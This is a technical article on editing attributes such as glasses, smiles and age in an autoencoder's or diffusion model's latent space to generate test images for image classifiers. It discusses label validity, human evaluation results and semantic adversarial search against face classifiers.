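# Editing attributes in an autoencoder's latent space to make test images for vision classifiers

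## What an attribute edit is, and what makes an image a fair test

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a label to an image. Attribute editing is one way to make test images for classifiers. A generative model, a second neural network built to produce images, changes one nameable property of an existing photograph (such as glasses, hair length or petal colour) and should leave the rest unchanged. The tester runs the classifier on the image before and after the edit and compares the two outputs.

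Suppose the photograph shows a smiling woman, and a classifier that detects smiles correctly outputs "smiling". The tester uses a slider-like control to add glasses, and the model produces a picture of the same woman wearing glasses, with what looks like the same smile. The classifier now outputs "not smiling". Glasses have no bearing on whether someone is smiling, so the classifier may be at fault, but the model may instead have flattened the smile a little while adding the glasses.

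Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, used nearly the same method to test a classifier that detects smiling. They trained it on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with true-or-false labels for 40 attributes. They then checked whether its output changed when a generative model edited a face, for example by making it older or giving it heavier makeup.

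### Why testers make pictures instead of collecting them

People usually check a classifier on a test set of labelled photographs that were kept out of training. These sets are drawn from whatever photographs were available, so they contain few examples of unusual combinations. *HSFM* (2026), a paper on making classifiers more robust, reports only 180 blond men among CelebA's 19,962 test photographs. A hair-colour classifier could get all of them wrong and still score 99.1% overall. The same paper includes a more imbalanced version of the data, whose training set has 5,000 blond women but 100 blond men, and 5,000 non-blond men but 100 non-blond women. On a test set with all four groups of equal size, the baseline classifier reached 74.5% on average and 50.0% on its worst group. Glasses are also fairly rare. *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (2023) reports them in 6.46% of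 CelebA's training photographs, and each further attribute the tester asks for leaves fewer examples.

Gathering more photographs solves only part of this. On real photographs, the classifier that Denton and colleagues tested wrongly reported a smile on 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup, against 12.3% of those without. The photographs can't show whether makeup caused the difference, because in CelebA heavy makeup tends to occur with other attributes, such as longer hair and the absence of a beard. To find out, the tester would like two pictures of the same face that differ in only one respect. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) mentions pictures of one person with and without glasses as an example of data that is expensive to collect. Age is harder than glasses, because the two photographs would have to be taken years apart.

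### Encoders, decoders and latent codes

An attribute is a nameable property of an image that can be given a value, such as 1 for glasses, 0 for none, and perhaps something in between for a faint pair. Many models that edit attributes are autoencoders, which consist of an encoder that compresses an image into a list of numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder that rebuilds an image from it. In Lample and colleagues' network, an input image has just under 200,000 pixel values and its latent code has 2,048 numbers, so the code can't hold a pixel-by-pixel copy.

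For editing, the decoder takes the attribute values as a second input. Write $x$ for the photograph, $y$ for its true attribute values, $E$ for the encoder and $D$ for the decoder. Then

$$\text{reconstruction} = D(E(x),\,y), \qquad \text{attribute edit} = D(E(x),\,y')$$

where $y'$ differs from $y$ in one or more values. In the example, $y'$ has glasses set to 1, and $E(x)$ has to carry everything else: the smile, the woman's identity, the lighting, the background. The reconstruction is never a perfect copy of the photograph, and a careful tester runs the classifier on it as well. If the output already changes there, the glasses had nothing to do with it.

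Three families of generative model are common in this field. One is the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and whose decoder works from a random sample drawn from the distributions these define. Training minimises the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, plus a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) say that the random sampling makes the latent space smooth, so that nearby codes give similar pictures.

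A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns random codes into images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those images from real ones. Engineers train the two together, adjusting the generator until the discriminator can no longer do this reliably. A plain GAN has no encoder and no input for attributes, so Denton and colleagues added an encoder and looked for latent directions, vectors in latent space along which mainly one attribute changes. To find the direction for an attribute, they fitted a linear classifier that separates the codes of faces with the attribute from those without it, and took the vector perpendicular to the boundary. Adding a multiple of that vector to a code strengthens or weakens the attribute.

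To train a diffusion model, engineers add noise to images step by step until only noise is left, and fit a network to undo the steps. They then generate an image by running the network repeatedly on fresh noise. Latent diffusion models do this on the latent codes of an autoencoder, which reduces the computation, though it remains substantial. In the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, generating one picture in the style of ImageNet (a large collection of everyday photographs in a thousand classes) took about two seconds with a diffusion model and about 0.012 seconds with a VAE.

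### Visible and invisible changes

The classic adversarial example is an image plus a small disturbance of its pixels, $x' = x + \delta$, computed to make a classifier fail. The attacker limits the size of $\delta$ so that a person sees no difference. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) instead studies an attacker who can change only attributes such as eyeglasses or hair colour. In one demonstration, a Fader Network adds glasses to a woman's face, and a gender classifier's output switches to male. The glasses are visible, but they give a person no reason to think the woman is now a man.

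The difference between attribute edits and pixel disturbances matters to testers because an attribute edit can show an ordinary change, such as a person putting on glasses. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) observe that pixel disturbances hardly ever occur unless an attacker adds them or the camera malfunctions, and they assign them more to security testing than to checking whether a classifier does its everyday work. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, still hold that such attacks rarely correspond to realistic failures.

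However, because an attribute edit visibly changes the picture, it doesn't guarantee that the smile is still there, as a change too small to see would.

### The problem of the expected answer

To count an error, the tester has to know the right answer, but a generated image doesn't come with a label as a photograph in a test set does. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Riccio and Tonella describe the usual workaround, which is to start from an image with a known label, change it a little, and assume that the label still holds. For example, if a photograph of a woman is labelled "smiling" and the edit adds glasses, the tester assumes that "smiling" is still correct.

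That assumption can fail without anyone noticing. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows a row of faces that a program altered until a smiling classifier changed its output. In three of them the alteration is subtle. On close inspection, two of the three have really stopped smiling and one still smiles. A tester who trusted the original labels would record three failures, and for two of them the classifier would be right. (The purpose there was to explain the classifier, so a vanished smile was no defect.)

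The original label may also be unreliable. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA photographs. They disagreed about eyeglasses in 3 pictures, all of which showed glasses pushed up onto the head, and about smiling in 141. The team also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, and in 196 of those pairs the dataset's own labels for smiling contradicted each other. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still lists inconsistent and partly inaccurate labels among the difficulties of working with CelebA.

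In the running example, almost everyone agrees on the attribute, whether a face has glasses, but people can disagree on the label, whether a faint smile counts as smiling. A classifier whose output flips on a faint smile has not clearly made a mistake, so a tester does better to start from a broad smile.

### What a fair test requires

Four things have to hold before the changed output counts against the classifier.

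1. The attribute changes as asked: a viewer would agree that the woman now wears glasses.
2. Nothing else changes. The degree to which an editor achieves this is its selectivity.
3. The image is valid, which means that a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain, here "smiling" or "not smiling".
4. The edit preserves the label, so that a person would still call this particular face smiling.

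When an image is valid and someone has confirmed its assumed label, it meets the last two requirements, and misclassifying it is a true failure. The first two requirements determine whether the tester can conclude that the glasses caused the failure. Denton and colleagues point out that when a classifier's score changes after an edit, the classifier is sensitive either to the attribute or to something else the edit changed. When they increased the makeup on a face, for instance, the hair often changed too.

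Newer editors still have this problem. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) compares several of them on faces. When the task was to remove a smile, four editors left part of it in place, and two others changed the person's gender along with the expression. When the task was to make a face older, three editors added eyeglasses, so a test of the effect of age that used them would partly measure the effect of glasses. The paper promotes a competing editor and bases these judgments on example pictures, which show that such errors happen but not how often.

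Researchers measure each requirement separately because meeting one is little evidence of meeting the others. A model that returns the photograph unchanged, for example, meets every requirement except the first. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which edits glasses, smiles and open mouths with a diffusion model, scores the success of an edit with classifiers that recognise glasses and smiles. It scores reversibility, meaning whether undoing the edit brings back the original, with a separate measure of image difference.

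### Realism and validity

The four requirements do not include realism, the degree to which an image passes for a real photograph. Realism is separate from validity. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally altered picture of a dog, which may look thoroughly artificial while everybody still recognises an animal. The same difference appears with edited faces. When Lample and colleagues showed people faces with a smile added or removed, the viewers took only 31.4% of them for real photographs but identified the intended expression correctly in 97.1%.

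An image can also be realistic but invalid. A photograph of a car is realistic, but it is invalid for an animal classifier, which will output the name of some animal anyway. A case closer to the smiling classifier comes from Wu and colleagues, who found CelebA photographs in which, for example, a microphone hides the mouth. Nobody can tell whether the mouth is open, and they labelled 797 images "information not visible" for that attribute. Even a realistic and valid image can be a bad test. One generator in the study by Riccio and Tonella started from house numbers showing a 5, and one of the images it produced was a convincing house number that people read as a 1.

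Some testers therefore tell their human judges to ignore realism. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on generated pictures with increasing amounts of snow or cartoon style. Its judges sorted images into "class", "partly class" and "not class", and were told in writing that the task was not to check whether the samples looked realistic.

This leniency has a practical reason. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) applies a strict test of realism, which trains a new classifier to separate real images from generated ones and checks whether its accuracy falls to about 50%, the level of guessing. No generative model in the study passed on full-colour images. Accuracy fell to that level only after the researchers removed most of the information in the images. On this evidence, requiring test images to be indistinguishable from photographs would leave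 testers with nothing to use. But if a newly trained classifier can detect traces of the generator, the classifier under test might react to them too, and its failure would then come from the traces rather than the glasses.

Researchers draw different conclusions from a classifier's failure on an edited image. Some regard it as a natural failure, one that ordinary photographs would also cause. Others treat the edit as a controlled experiment on what the classifier's output depends on, whether or not similar photographs exist. Still others use edits to diagnose a classifier's weaknesses, or to certify that it has none within a given range of attribute values. Which conclusion is justified depends on whether only the chosen attribute changed, whether the image is still valid and has the same correct label, and whether the classifier would fail on a comparable real photograph.

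## How an autoencoder learns to set an attribute

Whether an edit changes only the glasses depends heavily on where the model stores information about them. The model has to learn to control glasses without before-and-after pairs. CelebA labels whether the person in each photograph wears glasses, but it has no copy of the same photograph without them, so no training example shows a correct edit. Lample and colleagues addressed this in 2017 by removing the attribute from the latent code and supplying it to the decoder separately. Later editing models relax or replace that removal.

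### Why a decoder ignores the attribute

Several earlier models gave the decoder a label alongside the code. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2014) kept the code for handwriting style fixed, changed the digit's label, and obtained different digits in the same handwriting. In *Adversarial Autoencoders* (2015), the decoder also receives the label, so the code has to hold whatever the label leaves out. In *Attribute2Image*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2015) trained a variational autoencoder on images of faces and birds. It combines the attributes with a code for the foreground and keeps a separate code for the background. In *Invertible Conditional GANs for image editing*, Perarnau, van de Weijer and colleagues (2016) started from a GAN that takes attribute values as input, then trained encoders to find the code and attribute values of a real photograph. Lample's team compared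 its own model with this one, called IcGAN.

Supplying a label doesn't ensure that the decoder uses it. Suppose engineers train an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$ only to rebuild $m$ training photographs $x$ from their codes and their true attribute values $y$. They minimise the reconstruction loss, which is the squared difference between each photograph and its rebuilt version, averaged over the photographs:

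$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)} \lVert D(E(x),\,y) - x \rVert^2$$

The encoder receives the whole photograph, including the glasses, and its code can represent them. The decoder can therefore draw the glasses from the code alone, and $y$ adds no information. If the tester later switches $y$ from 1 to 0, the output still shows the woman wearing glasses, because the decoder never learned to depend on $y$.

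Cheung, Bansal and colleagues (2014), in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks*, trained an autoencoder on faces, each labelled with one of seven expressions. The decoder received the expression label and a code of 793 numbers. When they trained it without any safeguard, changing the label had no effect on the face, because information about the expression had spread across hundreds of numbers in the code. Using a code of fewer than ten numbers avoided the problem but made training far harder. Hu, Szabó and colleagues (2017), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation by Mixing Them*, describe a general version of this failure, the shortcut problem, in which an autoencoder encodes the whole image in one part of its code and doesn't use the other parts.

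Cheung's team added a penalty on the covariance between the label and each number in the code. Covariance measures only linear relations, so each number could have zero covariance with the label while a more complicated combination of them still revealed the expression. Lample's team used a neural network, which can detect such combinations.

### Removing the attribute from the code

Unlike the discriminator in a GAN, the one in a Fader Network never sees an image. It receives the latent code $E(x)$ and outputs a probability for each attribute, for instance a 90% chance that the photograph behind this code shows glasses. Its loss is small when it gives the true values a high probability:

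$$L_{\text{dis}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid E(x))$$

The engineers train the encoder and decoder on a combined loss, which adds to the reconstruction error a term for how badly the discriminator does:

$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ \lVert D(E(x),\,y) - x \rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda \log P(1-y \mid E(x)) \Big]$$

Here $1-y$ is the wrong answer, such as "no glasses" for a face that has them. The added term shrinks as the discriminator assigns the wrong answer a higher probability, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight relative to reconstruction accuracy. An encoder could lower the term for a while by making codes of faces with glasses resemble codes of faces without them, and vice versa, but the discriminator would soon learn the swap. The lasting solution is an attribute-invariant code, from which the discriminator can't predict the attribute.

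Once the code contains no sign of glasses, the decoder can rebuild a face with glasses only by using $y$, so changing $y$ changes the picture. Training doesn't guarantee that the code reaches this state, because it can still contain traces of glasses that the discriminator misses. The engineers discard the discriminator after training.

If $\lambda$ is too small, information about the glasses stays in the code, the decoder relies on it, and the attribute control has little or no effect. If $\lambda$ is too large, the encoder also discards other details of the face, because the numbers that encode an attribute usually encode other details too. Many slightly different faces then fit the same code, and a decoder trained on squared error minimizes its error by producing roughly their average, which looks blurred.

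Lample and colleagues started with $\lambda = 0$, so that the model trained as an ordinary autoencoder, and raised it linearly to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 training steps. They call this slow increase critical because without it, the discriminator's loss disturbed the encoder too much, even at low $\lambda$. They also fed the attribute values into every layer of the decoder and applied dropout to the discriminator, randomly switching off 30% of its units at each step, which they found extremely helpful.

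### One training step in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a photograph of a woman with glasses, so $y = 1$, is reduced to one pixel on the dark frame of the glasses. The pixel's brightness is 0.2, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Bare skin would be 0.9.

The code is also a single number, $z = 1$, and it carries a trace of the glasses. The decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = 0.9 - 0.5z - 0.1y = 0.3$$

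so the squared error is $(0.3 - 0.2)^2 = 0.01$. Setting $y$ to 0 would brighten the pixel only from 0.3 to 0.4. The frame would still be there, since most of the darkening comes from $z$.

The discriminator computes the probability of glasses as $\sigma(2z)$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For $z = 1$, the probability is 0.881 and the discriminator's loss is $-\ln 0.881 = 0.127$. Training updates the discriminator first, with a gradient step of size 0.1 that raises its weight from 2 to 2.012 and the probability to 0.882.

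The encoder and decoder come next, with $\lambda = 0.1$. Two slopes act on $z$.

- The reconstruction error has a slope of $-0.1$. A larger $z$ would darken the pixel and bring it closer to the photograph.
- The discriminator term has a slope of $+1.77$, or $+0.177$ after multiplying by $\lambda$. A larger $z$ would make the glasses easier to detect.

The sum is $+0.077$, so a gradient step of size 0.1 lowers $z$ from 1 to 0.992. (Real training adjusts the encoder's weights, which changes $z$.) The same step raises the decoder's weight on $z$ from 0.5 to 0.52 and its weight on $y$ from 0.1 to 0.12. The rebuilt pixel is now 0.264, closer to 0.2 than before, and switching $y$ shifts it by 0.12 instead of 0.10.

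With $\lambda = 0.01$, the slopes would add up to $-0.082$, and $z$ would rise to 1.008. The trace of the glasses would grow stronger, which is how the control comes to do nothing when $\lambda$ is too small. With the larger weight, many such steps can bring $z$ close to 0 for every face. The decoder then reaches 0.2 only if its weight on $y$ is 0.7, and setting $y$ to 0 gives 0.9, bare skin. (The values of $\lambda$ here aren't comparable with the real 0.0001, because the right weight depends on how the two losses are scaled.)

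### Values between and beyond yes and no

The training labels are only 0 and 1, but the trained decoder is a continuous function of its inputs, so it also accepts 0.5 or 2 and usually produces a picture between or beyond the two cases it was trained on. Lample's team therefore named the model after the faders on a sound engineer's mixing desk. Cheung's team had earlier pushed expression values as far as 5 and $-5$. High values greatly exaggerated the expression, and negative values gave a kind of opposite, with closed eyes where the exaggerated face had open ones.

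Slider values between "no" and "yes" have no calibrated meaning. Nothing in training ties 0.5 to a half-visible pair of glasses, or to a face that half of all viewers would describe as wearing glasses. Perarnau and colleagues chose not to train their GAN on intermediate values because yes/no attributes have no such labels. A setting of 0.5 may produce thin frames on one face and nothing on another, and equal steps of the slider need not produce equal changes. A tester can report that a smile classifier's output flipped at 0.7 on one face, but must measure how much each image changed before comparing that result with 0.7 on another face or on an age slider.

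The flower experiment by Lample and colleagues shows that a slider can be defined loosely. It also shows an edit that changes only appearance, whereas putting glasses on a face adds an object. They used the Oxford-102 dataset, which has about 9,000 photographs of flowers in 102 categories. The dataset has no colour labels, but each photograph has ten captions by different writers, and the team labelled a flower "pink" if the word appeared in at least five of them. Raising the value for pink turned flowers pink while the background stayed the same. Lowering it on pink flowers turned them yellow or orange. The label records only whether a flower is pink, so the data and the network determined the replacement colour. The team reports these results as example pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, without measurements.

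### What people saw in the edited faces

Lample's team used workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to measure the results for faces. The study covered three attributes (open mouth, smile and glasses) and five kinds of image: real photographs, and reconstructions and edits from both the Fader Network and IcGAN. Each edit switched the attribute to its other value, so the figures for glasses, for example, combine edits that added them with edits that removed them.

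To assess naturalness, the workers judged whether each image was a real photograph or a fake generated by a graphics engine, after seeing four real and four fake examples. For each attribute, they judged 500 images, 100 of each kind, with ten workers per image. In 15 separate experiments, one for each combination of attribute and kind of image, workers judged whether the person had an open mouth, a smile or glasses. Each of these experiments used 100 images, with ten workers per image.

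| Images | Judged real: mouth | Judged real: smile | Judged real: glasses | Attribute seen: mouth | Attribute seen: smile | Attribute seen: glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 92.6% | 87.0% | 88.6% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 97.6% |
| Fader reconstructions | 88.4% | 75.2% | 78.8% | 91.8% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Fader edits | 79.0% | 31.4% | 45.3% | 66.2% | 97.1% | 76.6% |
| IcGAN reconstructions | 22.7% | 21.7% | 14.8% | 88.1% | 91.7% | 86.2% |
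| IcGAN edits | 11.4% | 22.9% | 9.6% | 10.1% | 9.9% | 47.5% |

For edits, "attribute seen" is the share of answers that matched the new value. An edit that did nothing would score far below 50%, because viewers would correctly report the old value. Viewers judged the mouth correctly in 89.0% of real photographs, so an unedited mouth should score about 11%. IcGAN scored 10.1% for mouths and 9.9% for smiles, about what we would expect if it left them unchanged.

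The Fader Network did change the attributes, but not reliably. Viewers didn't see the intended value in nearly a quarter of the answers about glasses and a third of those about mouths. Edits to the mouth were the least visible and looked the most natural, possibly because many of them changed very little. This can't be confirmed because visibility and naturalness were tested in separate experiments. Edits to smiles were easy to see but looked the least natural.

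The small display size probably made all the generated images look better. The Fader Network produces images of 256 by 256 pixels, but the workers saw every image at 64 by 64, the size of IcGAN's output, partly so that sharpness alone wouldn't decide their answers. A classifier that reads the full-size image would receive blur and small faults that the workers couldn't have seen.

The study didn't measure whether the edited face still looked like the same person. The team acknowledged that it should have, but considered it unnecessary because reconstructions were very close to the originals (a root-mean-square error of 0.0009, against 0.028 for IcGAN) and because they hadn't noticed edits changing a person's identity. That error was measured on images with unchanged attributes, so it is weak evidence about identity after an edit. If an edit made to test a smile classifier also changed the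 person's identity, the two pictures would differ in more than the smile.

### Checking the picture instead of the code

He, Zuo and colleagues (2017), in *AttGAN*, argue that requiring the latent code to be fully invariant to an attribute is too strict. An attribute is correlated with many other facial features, so removing every sign of it from the code also removes information that the decoder needs. To make gender unpredictable, for example, an encoder would have to discard much of the information about the jaw, eyebrows and hair. The researchers blame this loss for the blur they saw in images from Fader Networks, especially images with added glasses.

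AttGAN puts no restriction on the code and checks the output instead. During training, the decoder produces an image with new attribute values, and a classifier trained on real photographs checks whether the image shows them. The loss for the encoder and decoder has three parts:

$$L = 100\,L_{\text{rec}} + 10\,L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{rec}}$ is again a reconstruction error, but it uses absolute instead of squared differences to reduce blur. $L_{\text{cls}}$ is large when the classifier does not detect the requested attributes in the edited picture. $L_{\text{adv}}$ comes from a standard GAN discriminator, which compares edited pictures with real ones. The decoder can no longer ignore the attribute input, because if a face decoded with "no glasses" still had glasses, $L_{\text{cls}}$ would increase, whatever the code contained.

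This loss does not directly require the rest of the face to stay the same after an edit, because the reconstruction term applies only to images decoded with their original attributes. He and colleagues suggest that the ability to preserve details carries over from reconstruction to editing because the two tasks are similar and share one network. That is a plausible explanation of their results, but it does not guarantee that a particular edit will preserve the other details.

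He's team also removed parts of AttGAN's loss one at a time. Without $L_{\text{rec}}$, the attributes were correct but the faces looked like different people. Without $L_{\text{adv}}$, the output looked like a plain reconstruction with some noise, and the attributes didn't visibly change. The team suspects that this noise was an adversarial example that made the attribute classifier predict the requested attributes without a visible edit. Only the discriminator limits this noise in AttGAN, and if some remains in the finished model's output, it might also affect the classifier under test.

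Adding Lample's invariance term to AttGAN still let the attributes change correctly, but it 
produced artifacts and shifted the shapes of noses and mouths. These models were trained on thirteen attributes at once, which makes invariance especially harmful because the code has to lose information about all thirteen. A tester who needs only a control for glasses would lose much less. In a separate comparison, where each Fader Network handled one attribute, an independent classifier detected the requested change about as often as in AttGAN's pictures, but it detected more unwanted changes to other attributes. Both that classifier and the one inside AttGAN were trained on CelebA, which may have favoured AttGAN.

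### Diffusion autoencoders

Most newer editing methods use diffusion models. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid shift to these models among researchers who edit images to explain classifiers. Diffusion models offer a different way to keep the rest of the picture unchanged, and *Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021) combines it with an encoder.

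The model describes an image in two parts, a semantic code and a noise map. An encoder produces the semantic code, which consists of 512 numbers. The decoder is a diffusion model that receives this code at every step while it turns noise into an image. It uses a deterministic variant of diffusion, so the same noise and the same code always give the same image. Engineers can therefore also run it backwards to find the noise that would have produced a given photograph, a procedure called inversion. The noise map is as large as the image, 49,152 numbers for a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, and it stores details that the semantic code lacks.

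Preechakul and colleagues edit a face by moving its semantic code along a latent direction and decoding the new code with the original noise map. They find the direction with a linear classifier, much as Denton's team did for a GAN. They need attribute labels only for this step, which comes after the autoencoder is trained.

When the team kept the semantic code and drew new noise, only small details of the hair, skin, eyes or mouth changed, whereas changing the semantic code produced a different person. The model thus separates broad content from fine detail, but glasses, smile, identity and lighting all share the 512 numbers of the semantic code. Unlike a Fader Network, the model is not trained to make that code attribute-invariant, so how well an edit avoids changing other attributes depends on the direction in which it moves the code.

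The diffusion autoencoder reconstructs photographs more accurately than StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN. On 30,000 faces, it scored 0.991 on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. StyleGAN2 scored 0.677 or 0.827, depending on the method of finding a code for the photograph. The diffusion autoencoder's score also fell to 0.677 when random noise replaced its noise map, so the noise map accounts for most of the advantage. For a tester, better reconstruction means that less of the difference between a photograph and its edit comes from reconstruction error. Unusual photographs can reconstruct well even though their codes fall outside the range the model has learned, but edits of such codes are unreliable. *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025) changes the training method and presents example pictures in which the same kind of attribute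 edit still works.

Bender and colleagues build their editor around an encoder that stays fixed while the decoder is in training. For CelebA this encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and the team trains a diffusion decoder to produce images from its codes. They then fit one direction $v_k$ to each labelled attribute, with all directions at right angles to one another. Each image has a coefficient $c_k$ for how far its code lies along that direction, and an edit replaces it with a new value $c_k'$:

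$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\,v_k$$

The new value is the highest or lowest found in a set of real images, depending on the direction of the edit. This partly solves the problem of uncalibrated sliders, because the model never sets an attribute beyond what some real image shows. But it limits only that one coefficient, so the edited code as a whole may still be a combination that no real face has.

The rest of the image again comes from inversion. Bender's team mostly uses a version that stores the noise for every step, which reproduces the original exactly if the code is unedited. They describe the division between code and noise as "empirical, not an orthogonality guarantee". Even perpendicular directions in the code may not produce separate changes in the picture. So when they use edits to find out which attributes a classifier depends on, they encode each edited picture again and count it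 only if the intended coefficient moved in the requested direction. Unlike AttGAN, which checks the output during training, they check each finished picture. This confirms that the attribute moved, but others may have moved too.

### Editing through text

A text-to-image diffusion model takes attributes from a text description rather than from a separate input. It turns the description into a list of vectors, one for each word or part of a word, and these vectors guide every step from noise to image. To edit a photograph, the user inverts it to noise, changes the words that describe the attribute, and runs the model forward again from that noise. The model then takes the attribute from the text and everything else from the noise.

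*Causal-Adapter* (2025) makes this more precise by writing numerical attribute values into the vectors. The large text-to-image model stays fixed, and training adjusts only a smaller added network and the attribute vectors. The method also uses a diagram of which attributes cause which. If the diagram has a link from age to baldness, an edit that makes a man older may also remove his hair. This is useful for predicting how the man would look at seventy, but a tester who wants to isolate the effect of age would have to remove that link.

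The strength of such an edit usually depends on guidance. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the description and once without it, then multiplies the difference by a chosen weight. A single weight strengthens every attribute in the description, including those the user didn't change. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) uses a list of attribute values instead of text, sorts the attributes into groups, and gives each group its own weight. The user can then increase the weight for glasses without also exaggerating age.

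These editors can also retain an attribute's old value in the part of the encoding that should hold everything else. Preechakul's team found that the noise map of an ordinary diffusion model depends strongly on the original pixels and preserves the overall composition and background colours. Dark glasses frames could leave a similar trace in the noise map. An editor would then need a higher weight to remove the glasses, which would also change more of the face.

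## The case that a failure found by editing is a natural failure

Once a model has working controls for attributes such as glasses and age, a program can adjust them until the classifier under test fails. Researchers who regard such a failure as natural rely on two premises. The first is that the model learned from real photographs how faces vary, so the pictures it produces could occur. The second is that the edit doesn't change the correct label. If both hold, the tester has found a real mistake before anyone has taken a photograph that causes it.

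Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, proposed such a search as an alternative to pixel disturbances, which a deployed classifier is unlikely to receive. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, make the argument more exact. They assume that real images lie on a manifold, a smooth surface that takes up almost none of the space of possible pixel combinations. Random pixel values nearly always look like noise, whereas a small move along the surface leads from one plausible picture to another, such as a handwritten 8 with a shorter tail. In their experiments, ordinary adversarial examples left the surface almost at right angles, so they searched along the surface instead. By their definition, a picture $\tilde{x}$ made from an image with label $y$ is an on-manifold adversarial example if

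$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every other label } y'$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $p$ is the true probability of a label given the picture. The classifier is then wrong about a picture that could occur and whose correct label is still $y$. That is a generalisation error, the same kind of error that a test set of held-out photographs measures. Stutz and colleagues also found that training on such examples improved accuracy on new images.

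This definition assumes both premises. The team knew the true manifold only for artificial images, which they made by rotating and stretching letters from 1,000 fonts by known rules. For faces, they had to learn the manifold with a generative model, whose quality clearly limited the results. They also trained a separate model for each label, so that a search starting from a female face would produce only female faces. A Fader Network or AttGAN does not restrict its output to one label in this way.

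### Searching over attribute values

Joshi and colleagues applied the argument to attributes. In their view, the pictures an attribute model can make from one photograph approximate that photograph's natural variations, so a search confined to those pictures should find natural failures.

Write $x$ for the photograph, $a$ for the attribute values, and $G(x, a)$ for the edited picture. The classifier gives each label a score, and $i$ is the original label. The search looks for values of $a$ that minimise

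$$L(a) = \max\Big(0,\; f(G(x,a))_i - \max_{t \neq i} f(G(x,a))_t\Big)$$

The loss is the original label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, but that would make the loss zero for every correctly classified picture and end the search at once.) At each step, the program computes how the loss depends on the pixels of the edited picture, traces this back through the decoder to the attribute values, and changes those values to reduce the loss. The decoder and classifier don't change. This search adjusts between one and six attribute values, whereas a pixel attack can minimise the same loss by adjusting every pixel value. Both methods need access to the classifier's internals.

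The classifier labelled CelebA faces as male or female. Its only input was the picture, so the relevant label is the person's perceived gender. Its accuracy on test photographs was 99.7% according to the main text and 95.6% according to the appendix. The team edited 500 test photographs with several models and measured how often the classifier still gave the original label. For comparison, they tried ten random settings per photograph and kept the one with the highest classifier loss.

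| Model | Attributes | Accuracy, optimised edits | Accuracy, worst of ten random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Fader Network | Glasses | 52% | 89% |
| One Fader Network | Age | 35% | 96% |
| One Fader Network | Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| One Fader Network | Glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% |
| One Fader Network | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| One Fader Network | Glasses, age, smile | 3% | 87% |
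| Three Fader Networks in a row | Glasses, age, nose shape | 18% | 55.6% |
| Three Fader Networks in a row | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20% | 93% |
| AttGAN | Glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

A second classifier, which judged age, gave similar results. Optimised edits reduced its accuracy to 48% to 70% when they changed one attribute, and to 7% to 28% when they changed three attributes with a single Fader Network. Its accuracy was 84% to 93% after the worst of ten random edits with those models. The team also edited the time of day in street scenes and showed examples in which a classifier then mistook cars for trucks or traffic signs.

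### How common the failures are

Because there are only two labels, a face counts as correct in the last column only if the classifier was right on all ten random edits. For glasses, 89% of faces met this standard. The other 11% had between one and ten failing edits each, so between 1.1% and 11% of all the random glasses edits failed. The search found a failing value for 48% of the faces.

The gap is larger for nose shape, where the search fooled the classifier on 86% of faces and ten random edits fooled it on 10%. Failing values exist for most faces, but a random value seldom hits one. If the vulnerable faces were all alike, failing values would fill only about 1.2% of the range from which the random values came. (Joshi's team doesn't report that range. If it was narrower than the range open to the search, this would account for part of the gap.)

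The optimised figure therefore measures whether a face has any slider setting that makes the classifier fail, and the random figure roughly indicates how many settings do. Neither is the rate at which the classifier would fail on new photographs, because people's noses and glasses don't follow the distribution of random slider settings. Accuracy can also be 99.7% on the test set and 14% after a search without contradiction, because the test set measures average accuracy over unselected photographs, and a natural failure can be so rare that it hardly affects that average.

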